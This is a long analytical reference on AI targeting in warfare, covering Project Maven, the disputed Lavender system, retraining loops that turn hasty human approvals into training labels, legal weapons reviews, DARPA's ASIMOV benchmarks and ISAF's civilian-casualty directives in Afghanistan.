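The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video. Its first product, an algorithm for ScanEagle reconnaissance drones, reached the Middle East that December. A week after combat trials began, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

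The Intercept (2019) reported that outsourced crowd workers did the initial labeling. They found the work on websites that pay as little as $1 an hour for short, repetitive tasks, and some did not know they were helping the military. The job required no experience of war, since almost anyone can check whether a picture shows a truck. These labels contain no soldier's judgment about whether the truck is a lawful target.

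Even simple labels can fit one place better than another. The team had trained its algorithms on thousands of hours of archived video from the Middle East, but that footage differed from what the drones filmed where the team deployed. The team revised the algorithm six times in about eight days, according to a news report reposted by the blog Deep Blue Horizon (2017). Corrections can be that fast when people can see what the software got wrong.

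Maven has since grown into a platform for planning and directing operations, built by the US company Palantir. In a letter of March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg said it would become a program of record, which gives it stable long-term funding. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax, calls it the US military's primary AI operating system. US forces had by then carried out thousands of strikes on Iran in three weeks. Palantir says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

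Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Maven's object-recognition models were trained on millions of labeled images. It cites an official's statement that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and a report that one Army corps, with about 20 people, matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people reviewed 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. That calculation combines two separate claims, and neither shows that anyone has worked at that pace.

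### What is on record about Lavender

Israel's Lavender assesses people, and no picture shows whether someone belongs to an armed group. An analyst who labels a person an "operative" applies a definition to incomplete evidence.

Israel's armed forces, the IDF (2024), confirm that Lavender exists and call it a "general-purpose database" that cross-references intelligence about members of terrorist organizations. The IDF says its tools build on intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorized, and that being in the database is not enough to make someone a target. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one.

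This denial is hard to reconcile with a presentation from February 2023. The head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said the military had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this was Lavender or a tool based on the same technology, though it could not document when and where the army used such tools. The IDF may mean that the software only ranks people and an analyst identifies them.

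The presentation described a method called positive-unlabeled learning. Unlike the checkpoint model, which had examples of both threatening and harmless cars, this method uses a list of people the army considers militants and surveillance data on many others whom nobody has labeled. The model looks for characteristics that set the listed people apart and scores everyone else by how closely they resemble them. A book by the unit's commander suggests characteristics such as sharing a chat group with a suspected militant or repeatedly changing phones or addresses.

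Such a model has no examples of people whom an analyst investigated and found to be civilians. Men who keep moving to escape the bombing may look the same in the data as men who keep moving to avoid arrest, and the model can't learn from its training that the difference matters. Article 50 requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt, but when a model scores people, whoever sets the threshold decides how much doubt is enough.

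Human Rights Watch also warns about the definition used to compile the training list. Israel's military has banned Palestinian human rights organizations in the West Bank as terrorist groups, and a model trained on a list that used equally broad definitions would reproduce them. It is unknown whether Lavender's list used such definitions.

### What six officers allege

Most public claims about Lavender's use come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) draws on the same interviews, so it does not independently confirm the claims. The researchers interviewed in Woodcock and Rehak (2026), *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, find the accounts technically plausible, but they too rely on journalists' anonymous sources.

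| | The officers' allegations | The IDF's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for likely membership of an armed group's military wing | Organizes existing intelligence and does not predict who is a terrorist |
| Source data | Known operatives, with some civil defense workers among them | Intelligence that analysts have already assessed |
| Accuracy | 90 percent in a sample of several hundred people | No figure, but the IDF says it verifies the data regularly |
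| Human check | About 20 seconds for a junior target, mainly to confirm that he is male | An independent examination by an analyst and approval by an authorized officer |
| Civilian deaths | Preset limits, at one stage 15 or 20 for a junior operative | A separate assessment for each strike |

The sharpest disagreement is over how carefully people checked the AI recommendations. The IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). The written procedures can't settle the dispute, because officers in a hurry may not follow them. Senior Israeli officers debated whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny, according to a Washington Post report that The Jerusalem Post summarized.

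The officers said that intelligence staff checked a random sample of the people Lavender had marked, found 90 percent of the identifications correct, and received permission to rely on the system about two weeks into the war. At its peak, Lavender had marked 37,000 people, so an error rate of one in ten would mean 3,700 were wrongly identified. The error rate was probably higher on some days. One officer said that when targets ran short they attacked at a lower threshold, which brings in people who less closely resemble those on the list.

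The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. +972 first describes the 90 percent as accuracy in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and later treats the other 10 percent as people outside its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a civil defense worker could count as correct under the first standard but as an error under the second.

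One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers in the training data. This bothered him, and he said training on those workers' communication patterns made the model more likely to select civilians by mistake. If he is right, the team's loose use of the term changed the scores Lavender gave to people whose cases no analyst had considered.

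The alleged limits on civilian deaths show how past approvals could mislead a model. One officer said the army allowed 15 civilian deaths for a junior militant in the first week, and at another point as few as five. The accounts contain no claim that the army trained a model on its strike approvals. If an army did, a strike expected to kill ten civilians would appear as approved in one week and refused in another. Unless the training data also recorded the limit in force, the model might learn a limit somewhere in between, which no commander had ordered.

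An officer who defended Lavender said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This resembles Arkin's argument about anger and is somewhat persuasive, because a model with fixed settings gives the same data the same score regardless of who has just died. But people still chose the threshold, the definition of an operative and how long to spend checking. The same officer said that superiors shouted at his team for more targets. According to the NZ Herald, the IDF also used a related tool, the Gospel, to find more targets when its list ran low.

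### When approvals become new labels

An army has to retrain a model as the enemy changes its vehicles, phones and habits. The cheapest new labels are the decisions people make while using the model. These labels are valuable if an analyst has examined each case independently. If he has only confirmed that a voice was male, his decision is still recorded as "approved" and used in retraining as new evidence that the model was right.

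Retraining of this kind is a risk, but the reports on Maven and Lavender do not describe it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defense institute RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the Israeli model while it was in use. In the United States, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency plans a common platform for labels, models and detections, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The platform could make it easy to reuse machine output as training data or to record where each label came from. The agency's director said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, according to a copy of the Tom's Hardware article on SoylentNews.

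A short calculation shows how much the source of the labels matters. It is this reference's own illustration and uses no army's data. Take one class of cases, such as people whom a model considers because they use a phone that once belonged to a militant. Let m(t) be the share of them that the model rejects as targets after t rounds of retraining, r the share that experts would reject if they judged independently, and q the share of new labels that are independent. The remaining labels repeat the model's answers. If the retrained model reproduces the average of its labels, then

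m(t+1) = q r + (1 − q) m(t)

Subtracting r from both sides gives

m(t+1) − r = (1 − q)(m(t) − r)

Each round therefore leaves a fraction 1 − q of the gap between the model and the experts. The gap halves in ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − q) rounds, or about 7 when q is 0.10 and about 34 when q is 0.02. Suppose the experts would reject 30 percent of these people and the model starts by rejecting 10 percent.

| Rounds of retraining | Model's rejection rate, q = 0.10 | q = 0.02 | q = 0 |
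|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 18.2% | 11.9% | 10% |
| 10 | 23.0% | 13.7% | 10% |
| 20 | 27.6% | 16.6% | 10% |
| 40 | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10% |

With monthly retraining, 34 rounds would take almost three years. Raising q takes people a lot of work if the machine is fast. For every 1,000 approvals that repeat the model, people would have to make about 20 independent decisions to raise q to 0.02, or about 111 to raise it to 0.10.

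Engineers who know which labels are independent can give those labels more weight, or discard the rest, which makes q equal to 1. Training on fewer examples increases chance errors, especially for rare cases, but it stops the model from learning from its own answers. This is possible only if the army recorded whether each analyst decided before or after seeing the machine's answer, and set aside some cases for people to judge first.

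Real reviewers would not behave exactly as the formula assumes. Some would notice errors after seeing the machine's answer, which would close the gap faster. Others might approve cases the model had rejected, which would leave it below the experts' rate. If people review only the cases the model flags, nobody labels the rest, so retraining can't teach it about the attackers it missed.

The experts' rate may change as well. If their skill fades because the machine makes most of the decisions, r drifts and the model follows it. Suppose q is 0.10 and the experts' rejection rate falls by one percentage point per round, from 30 to 20 percent over ten rounds. The model's rate rises from 10 to 19.5 percent in the same period. An auditor would see the gap shrink from 20 points to half a point and might conclude that the model had nearly caught up with the experts. Measured against their original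 judgment, it would still be more than ten points short. (A lower r is not always a loss, since the enemy may have changed in a way that makes more of these people real militants.)

### What the labels leave out

Even an independent label records only what an expert thought when he made it. If an investigation later finds that the man who was killed had no link to an armed group, the case stays "approved" in the training data, and trains the model to approve similar people as targets, until someone changes the label. The IDF says it investigates exceptional incidents, but an investigation can improve a model only if its findings reach the people who retrain it.

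Findings like these could correct both the experts and the model. But they are incomplete, because an army learns little about the people it does not attack. Even after an air strike, there may be too little evidence to show whether a dead man was a militant, and investigators may apply the same loose definition that produced the label.

Approval records also omit plans an officer dropped before proposing them. In the convoy demonstration, an officer might have waited for the taxi to leave before attacking. The record would show an approved strike, and a model trained on it would learn nothing about waiting unless someone had recorded the delay and the reason for it.

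### Research on models trained on their own output

Computer scientists have studied a similar loop in generative models, which produce text or images. When each new version trains on the output of earlier ones, quality declines and rare kinds of content tend to disappear, a problem known as model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes it as inevitable when models train only on model-generated data, and warns that even a small proportion of such data can cause it.

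*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports less alarming results for small amounts of synthetic data. Training mixtures with 10 to 20 percent synthetic data maintained performance over one to three rounds, but performance got worse as the proportion rose. The short trials may explain some of the difference from other results, since damage can build up over many rounds. If an army's analysts copied the machine in nine cases out of ten, its training data would be far above the 10 to 20 percent range.

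It also matters whether the human data is new. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) notes that in earlier experiments models collapsed even when researchers kept a small fraction of the original human data in the training data. Adding fresh human data in every round can keep the error within bounds. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) cites studies that explored keeping all the old data and adding to it as a way to prevent collapse, but shows that this can't improve performance from round to round. An archive of veterans' labels might similarly stop a targeting model from getting worse without teaching it anything about an enemy's new tactics.

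Nobody has found a safe proportion of human data that an army could adopt. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) derive guarantees on the minimum rate of human data but call the exact minimum an open question. They add that an earlier bound can become meaningless for models with a very large number of possible outputs.

Choosing the data carefully can help as much as adding more of it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports an experiment with a pool of 32,768 original images, 10,000 generated ones and 10,000 fresh real ones. A model trained on 40,000 images selected from the pool for variety, using a measure called entropy, did far better than one trained on 40,000 random images from the same pool. It also outperformed a model trained on the original images alone.

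A medical study is closer to targeting because rare cases matter so much in diagnosis. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) retrained models on their own chest X-ray reports, 5,000 per generation. The reports' vocabulary shrank and the density of medical terms fell. Mixing in 25, 50 or 75 percent real data reduced the loss, and more real data worked better. In the study's image tests, filtering out poor synthetic examples helped even when only a quarter of the data was real. A targeting model might similarly lose unusual innocent explanations, such as a civilian carrying a militant's old phone, while still handling common cases well.

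The comparison has limits because a targeting model sorts cases rather than generating text or images. The recursion above also leaves out the chance errors that build up when each version trains on a limited sample of the previous version's output. In the recursion, even a 2 percent share of independent labels is eventually enough to keep the model stable, but in practice so small a share might not be.

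The experiments also treat human data as the standard to preserve. That is reasonable for a photograph or a doctor's report, but an expert's label on a proposed strike may be wrong. If the experts' judgment has already deteriorated, a larger share of fresh labels will only make the model match that worse judgment sooner.

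## Legal review and ethical testing before a weapon is used

Most states have a legal duty to examine a weapon before their armies use it, although engineers can retrain a targeting model afterward. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds that party.

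States fulfill this duty through a legal weapons review. Article 36 doesn't prescribe a procedure or a standard of evidence, and states don't have to publish the results. A 2006 guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) fills some of the gaps. It advises reviewers to start early and to consult military, medical and technical specialists as well as lawyers.

### The steps of a review

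1. The reviewers describe the weapon and its normal or expected use. A soldier can shoot a prisoner with any rifle, so the possibility of misuse doesn't make a weapon unlawful. In a United Nations transcript of talks on autonomous weapons, one delegation calls the legal standard prospective and "not of perfect prediction".
2. They identify the law that applies. Treaties ban some weapons outright, such as lasers designed to blind people permanently. General rules prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are indiscriminate by nature. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the expert group in those talks, would also prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires.
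3. They examine the evidence, such as tests of the weapon's accuracy, blast and failures.
4. They approve the weapon, approve it with restrictions, or reject it.
5. They review it again if the army changes it.

Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, who study weapons reviews, argue that reviewers must also test an autonomous weapon against the rules on choosing targets, because the weapon takes over part of that decision. Reviewers of an artillery shell don't have to check whether it can recognize a civilian, because the gun crew and their commander decide where it goes.

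### A loitering munition near a market

Suppose an army wants to buy a loitering munition, a small explosive drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. (The details and figures in this example are invented.) The operator draws a search area on a map. When the software recognizes a truck carrying a rocket launcher, the munition alerts the operator and starts its dive, which he can still call off.

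The munition would probably count as a lethal autonomous weapon system even though the operator can intervene. In another United Nations transcript, the chair of the expert group explains that classification depends on what a system can do. A weapon sent against a formation that officers have identified is treated differently from one that chooses its own targets within a class. Here the officers have chosen only the class, rocket trucks.

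In the manufacturer's tests on a desert range, the munition attacked 97 of 100 rocket trucks and none of the 300 other vehicles. A lawyer could reasonably conclude from these results that the munition can distinguish lawful targets from other vehicles in open country. But the brigade that wants it expects to fight in a town, where enemy launchers fire from streets around a market and drive off within minutes. This raises three questions that neither the lawyer nor the engineer can answer from the test report.

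The reviewer needs to know how units will actually use the munition. The manual tells operators to draw a new search area before each flight, but an officer who has run a drone team might warn that crews under rocket fire will reuse the previous day's area to save time. If that area contains a market that opens only on Tuesdays and Fridays, it could be nearly empty on Monday and crowded the next day.

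He also needs to know which civilian behavior will lead the software to make mistakes. Traders bring drainpipes and rolled awnings to the market on open trucks, and from above a bundle of pipes looks much like a set of launch tubes. None of the 300 vehicles on the range carried pipes. A trader could have told the engineer about this, and so could a soldier who had patrolled the town. They might also tell him that people run to a burning vehicle to help, so a second munition would probably kill more civilians than the first.

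Finally, he has to find out what the operator can do in the time available. The dive covers 400 meters at 50 meters a second, so it takes eight seconds. The munition can't pull out in the last two seconds, and sending the picture and the command takes another second. That leaves the operator five seconds to notice the alert, study the picture and press a button.

In a test at a desk, operators took an average of three seconds to tell pipes from launch tubes. That seems to leave enough time if they have nothing else to do, but an experienced operator would point out that he normally watches three munitions at once while talking on the radio. If he looks at the wrong screen for three seconds, he will probably be too late. The engineer can easily measure this if someone tells him to include the other screens and the radio in the test.

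With these answers, the lawyer could approve the munition for open country and restrict it elsewhere. In towns, it would have to keep circling until the operator confirmed the target. Search areas would expire after each flight, and each operator would control only one munition. The engineer would have to add trucks with pipes to the training data and repeat the test.

The review still can't settle whether a particular strike would cause excessive harm. Without the restrictions, either the commander who approved the search area would have to judge that, perhaps hours before anyone knew how crowded the street would be, or the operator would have to judge it in his five seconds. The lawyer can establish that neither is in a good position to do so, which is a strong reason to require confirmation.

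### How few states are known to hold reviews

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but counts over the past decade have usually found that about 20 or fewer are known to have a procedure for reviewing weapons. The true number may be higher, since a state can review weapons without telling anyone. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the expert group's session, Ukraine said that some parties to the Protocol lack review procedures, while some states outside it have effective ones.

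The United States is not a party to the Protocol but has reviewed new weapons since 1974. For autonomous weapons, it also has Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive calls for realistic testing and a legal review, and many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

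Under the 2023 version, a weapon may need to be approved again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially, or if the enemy is likely to respond in new ways. If the enemy begins hiding launchers under awnings, for example, the old test results for the munition near the market are out of date, even though nobody has altered the weapon. The expert group's draft of December 2025 specifically calls for a new review after changes to the weapon, but not after changes in the enemy's behavior.

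Legal reviews of weapons depend on lawyers who are free to object. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said afterwards that he did not want roadblocks to the president's orders. That September the Pentagon approved sending up to 600 military lawyers to serve as temporary immigration judges. Neither decision was about weapons reviews, and the new legal chiefs may be as careful as the old ones. But a lawyer who wants to reject a weapon that the leadership favors may now expect to be punished for it. And military lawyers learn how units use their weapons by advising commanders, which they aren't doing while they hear immigration cases.

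### What states agreed in 2026

Treaty talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, also covered reviews and testing. The expert group finished three years of work on September 4, 2026, by adopting a report with elements for a possible agreement.

In the group's last week, delegations argued over how realistic the tests should be. The December draft had called for "realistic simulations" of a weapon's use in its operational environment, but a later draft left out "realistic". Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of combat, and Ukraine said simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Australia also asked to restore "realistic". The United Kingdom replied that simulations might be unnecessary where an army could establish a weapon's performance in other ways.

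The United Kingdom has a point about simple weapons, because firing a hundred shells on a range can show how accurate they are. But the munition's desert test was also a real test, and it showed nothing about pipes. Ukraine's demand would have exposed the problem only if the people who built the simulation knew that traders carry pipes.

Delegations also disagreed about which changes should trigger a new review. The December draft covered changes with a "significant" impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Britain preferred "material", which it called more familiar in legal reviews. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, wanted to delete "significant" because states might read it too permissively.

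Frequent software updates make this choice important. An update might raise the munition's overall accuracy from 97 to 98 percent while making it worse at recognizing trucks with pipes. Someone who looked only at the average might skip the review. But if engineers retrained the model each month, fully reviewing every update would overwhelm the lawyers. An army could test each update on a standard set of difficult cases and call in the lawyers if any result got worse, though people would have to choose those cases and keep adding to them.

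On the last day, Turkey stated for the record that it read the agreed text's statements of what states "must" do, including the paragraph on legal reviews, only as descriptions of duties each state already had. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it did not accept that the paragraph bound it to Article 36. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had forced deletions and other fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

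The ICRC (2026) urged states to use the group's text as the basis for negotiating a binding treaty in 2027. Seven countries, including Brazil and New Zealand, proposed to the November review conference that negotiations begin. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the proposal.

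*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. The experts may recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The United Nations disarmament chief called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. For now, the agreement creates no new duty to review weapons. Parties to Additional Protocol I remain bound by Article 36, and other states follow their own policies and whatever customary law requires.

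### ASIMOV's scale of ethical difficulty

A review would be easier if the lawyer had a standard test of how an autonomous weapon handles hard choices. DARPA's ASIMOV program, which does not build weapons, is trying to create one. Its researchers develop benchmarks, which are sets of test scenarios with a scoring method, to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a weapon is for it.

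DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), compares the idea to technology readiness levels, which engineers use to rate how close an invention is to practical use. A weapon would receive a level for each of the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable). It might reach level 8 on one principle and level 5 on another.

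Research teams have to break each principle into things they can measure. Being responsible, for example, includes taking due care. To test for this in the market example, a team might check whether the munition's software estimated the harm to bystanders, assessed another target and could still stop the attack.

Evaluators need to see information from inside the software as well as its final decision. Suppose a munition holds its fire on a rocket truck beside a crowded stall. It may have detected the crowd and calculated that the harm would be too great, or it may have failed to detect the truck at all. An evaluator who saw only the decision would give it the same credit in both cases. ASIMOV's access points, called "test ports", would let the evaluator tell the two cases apart.

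The teams generate their scenarios with simulation software that imitates cameras, laser sensors and radar. They can then make a scenario harder by adding an enemy trick, changing the rules of engagement or cutting the communication link. DARPA set targets for the benchmarks in each of two 12-month phases:

| Measure | What it describes | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the intended cases that the benchmark can evaluate | 80% | 95% |
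| Repeatability | Share of trials in which the benchmark gives the correct level despite small variations | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far a team can cut the number of inputs and keep most of the coverage | None | Not yet set |

The table in DARPA's call defines repeatability by how often the benchmark returns the "correct" level, but its worked example counts how often similar scenarios receive the same level. If 30 of 50 do, repeatability is 60 percent. By that count, a benchmark that gave every scenario the same wrong level would score 100 percent. The example for coverage has a similar problem, because it accepts a measurement made "correctly, or without outputting an error", and software can give a bad answer without outputting an error.

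Small variations may also matter morally. Switching from a camera to radar should not change how difficult a scenario is, but moving one child into the street might. Before measuring repeatability, a team therefore has to decide which variations should not change the score.

DARPA (2024) announced in December that it had awarded seven contracts, to CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, the RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. The program manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". As of January 2026, DARPA's web page for the program, *ASIMOV*, gave the program's aims but no results, so there was no public evidence that the benchmarks could be used to distinguish a weapon that was ready from one that was not.

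### Where the reference answers come from

DARPA's table needs a standard for what counts as "correct". The call defines military operational values as the principles, standards or qualities that "are considered important" and guide military personnel in operations, but it doesn't specify who must consider them important. Taken literally, the definition could include the hostile attitudes toward noncombatants in the Army survey that Arkin cites. DARPA avoids this by also tying the benchmarks to law and doctrine, but these leave the hardest terms open to interpretation.

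The research teams propose both the tests and the reference answers, or "ground truth". A separate government team then evaluates the benchmarks. An advisory group on ethics and law reviews the scenarios and the algorithms' performance "from a human vantage point". DARPA expects military users to establish the number of conditions the benchmarks must cover, which is likely to exceed 100. This arrangement brings in more points of view than a panel of officers would, and it keeps companies that sell weapons from being the only judges of their own tests. But the answers still come from people's judgment, either directly or through rules that people have interpreted.

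A benchmark can safely mark a weapon down for attacking a clearly marked hospital that has no military use, because people agree that this is wrong. It is harder to score a strike on a headquarters when the strike would kill 60 civilians. The officers in Statman's experiment disagreed so widely about such a strike that any single reference answer would count many of them as wrong.

A testing team could rate a scenario's difficulty by how much independent judges disagree about it. For the hardest scenarios, the team could stop requiring a single right answer and check only whether the weapon avoids conduct that nearly all the judges reject, or whether it passes the decision to a person. This would be more honest than averaging the judges' answers, but it would require people who could judge the scenarios without first seeing what the machine did.

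DARPA also wants to measure ethical performance separately from technical performance. It accepts that synthetic data can't fully reproduce what real sensors record, but argues that the program aims to understand how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well they detect objects. Separating the two helps engineers identify which part of a system failed, but it can mislead a lawyer. If the munition mistakes drainpipes for rockets, it may attack a plumber even though its reasoning about rocket trucks is faultless. The lawyer would therefore need to see the technical results alongside the ethical score.

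### Whether tests can replace veterans

Simulation can cover far more cases than any veteran can. The munition left all 300 ordinary vehicles on the range alone, but a munition that wrongly attacked 1 percent of such vehicles would have about a 5 percent chance of passing that test, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If it inspected 400 trucks and vans a day at the market, a 1 percent error rate would mean four wrong attacks a day. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the engineers would have to test it on about 30,000 vehicles without a mistake. No army will drive that many past a munition on a range, but a computer can simulate them overnight.

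The calculation assumes that the test vehicles resemble the ones at the market. If trucks at the market carry pipes and the simulated ones don't, testing on 30,000 simulated trucks would make the engineers very confident in the wrong conclusion. A veteran who mentions the pipes may therefore improve the test more than another 10,000 simulated trucks would.

But engineers may not need the veteran for this. They could fly the munition's camera and software over a similar market for several weeks, with no explosive on board, and check every alert. The pipes would appear among the alerts on the first busy morning, along with things no veteran had mentioned. Recorded exercises could show that crews reuse old search areas and how long operators take to react. Veterans can also be wrong about such matters, particularly if they fought in another country or against an enemy with different weapons.

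This is the strongest case for replacing veterans, and it covers much of what the lawyer wanted to know about the munition. The case is weaker for civilians' behavior in wartime. An army can seldom observe an enemy-held market for weeks before it buys a weapon, and traders at a peaceful market don't scatter when they hear a drone. Investigations of past civilian harm can supply some of the missing cases, but only after people have died.

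The lawyer also can't determine from trials what error rate to accept. Trials might show that the restricted munition would wrongly attack one vehicle in 10,000 and that holding it back would let more rockets hit the army's own troops or a town behind them. Choosing between those risks is a judgment about acceptable harm. A review team can ask several experienced officers to make this judgment separately, before they see the manufacturer's recommendation, and record their reasons.

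## How experience changed the rules in Afghanistan and in US civilian harm policy

A legal review ends before the fighting starts, and after that an army often learns that a rule is bad only when its troops harm people unintentionally. This happened repeatedly to the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan between 2007 and 2011, and it is unusually well documented. ISAF commanders changed their guidance on air strikes and checkpoints after civilian deaths, and analysts measured what happened next.

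Much of that record comes from Sewall, Lewis and colleagues' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), known as the Joint Civilian Casualty Study. Sarah Sewall of Harvard led the study with the support of the American generals Stanley McChrystal and David Petraeus. Larry Lewis, the lead analyst, came from CNA, a research organization that works for the US military. The team interviewed troops across Afghanistan in early 2010.

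### Directives before 2009

President Hamid Karzai first complained publicly about civilian deaths in 2005. The coalition adopted rules for approving operations, and in June 2007 ISAF's commander issued a tactical directive, a written statement of how he wanted his troops to use force. Unlike rules of engagement, a tactical directive is not legally binding. More versions followed in 2008, after strikes that killed many civilians. These early efforts did not reduce high-profile incidents, according to *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), Lewis's later Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis paper on the decade's "enduring lessons."

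ISAF also set up a civilian casualty tracking cell in 2008 because, according to Every Casualty's *How civilian casualties were “tracked” in Afghanistan*, its leaders needed a way to respond to allegations. A handful of staff collected units' reports in a spreadsheet, but they had little training in analysis and could not check doubtful entries. In February 2010 McChrystal, by then ISAF's commander, was still asking whether incidents were linked to particular units or to how long a unit had been in the country, but nobody could answer him. Lewis dates the first reliable figures to 2009, the eighth year of the war.

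### One cycle of correction

In May 2009 a US bomber attacked buildings in Bala Balouk, in Farah province, during a battle with the Taliban. The Afghan government said 140 civilians died, while US investigators estimated about 26 and accepted that the true number might be higher. McChrystal took command the next month and issued a new directive on July 1. He expected leaders to limit air strikes on residential compounds. The U.S. Air Force's *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* quotes his warning against "winning tactical victories, but suffering strategic defeats".

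Analysts later showed that McChrystal had been right to focus on air strikes involving compounds. Air strikes caused 60 percent of the civilian deaths for which US forces were responsible between 2007 and mid-2009. Among strikes that harmed civilians, those involving a compound killed an average of ten civilians and wounded four, while the others killed an average of one and wounded none. These averages come from a February 2010 briefing, seven months after the directive. McChrystal had acted on a few notorious incidents and whatever early analysis he had.

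McChrystal's directive contained little that was new. One interviewee told Sewall and colleagues that the successive versions were practically the same if you put them side by side. McChrystal thought "directives only get you so far". He raised civilian casualties at daily briefings and kept questioning his officers about them until they believed he was serious.

Units then retrained. Air squadrons held weekly reviews of all their strikes, good or bad. Pilots and the soldiers who guide their bombs took monthly tests on the rules of engagement that included short scenarios to judge. One unit turned the directive into tactical scenarios for its crews and met monthly to review recordings of engagements. Aircrews started asking the soldiers who requested a strike whether they had seen a child. Marines in the south had come to rely on air strikes because these were fast and decisive. They went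 back to maneuvering on foot and using rifles, and called in aircraft last.

### Counting the result

In the first half of 2010, air attacks killed or wounded about half as many civilians as in the first half of 2009. Civilian casualties fell 73 percent for close air support from airplanes and 30 percent for helicopter attacks. One helicopter strike on three vehicles in Uruzgan, which killed 23 people, made up much of the 2010 helicopter total. Comparing the same months of each year avoids mistaking the usual winter lull for an effect of the directive.

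The UN mission's annual counts cover a longer period. They include harm by Afghan government forces as well as foreign ones.

| Year | Civilians killed by all sides | Killed by Afghan and foreign forces | Of these, killed from the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2,118 | 828 | 552 |
| 2009 | 2,412 | 596 | 359 |
| 2010 | 2,777 | 440 | 171 |
| 2011 | 3,021 | 410 | 187 |
| 2012 | 2,754 | 316 | 126 |

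The war got worse for civilians as a whole because insurgents killed more of them. The mission's *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict, 2009* records at least 5,978 civilian deaths and injuries that year, the most since 2001. Afghan and foreign forces caused 39 percent of civilian deaths in 2008 and 16 percent in 2010.

Deaths from air strikes had already fallen by a third between 2008 and 2009, and the directive was in force for only half of 2009. ISAF's database also shows a much smaller improvement than the UN's, with deaths from air strikes down by only 11 percent in 2010. It contains 136 such deaths for 2009 and 2010 together, compared with the UN's 530. Judgments of how well the directive worked could therefore differ considerably depending on the database used.

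Other things changed at the same time. ISAF roughly doubled in size between mid-2009 and late 2010 and fought more often, which should have raised civilian deaths and makes the drop in air casualties more impressive. Special operations forces changed how they chose targets. The study, which counts killed and wounded civilians together, also found more casualties from direct fire on the ground and from incidents at checkpoints and around convoys. The total caused by coalition forces therefore stayed about level until mid-2010 and fell only relative to the number of troops and the amount of fighting. CNA's *Protecting Civilians in Gaza* (2023) credits US and international forces in Afghanistan with a 20 percent reduction in the first year. A CNA analyst helped design the measures, so an outside evaluation would carry more weight.

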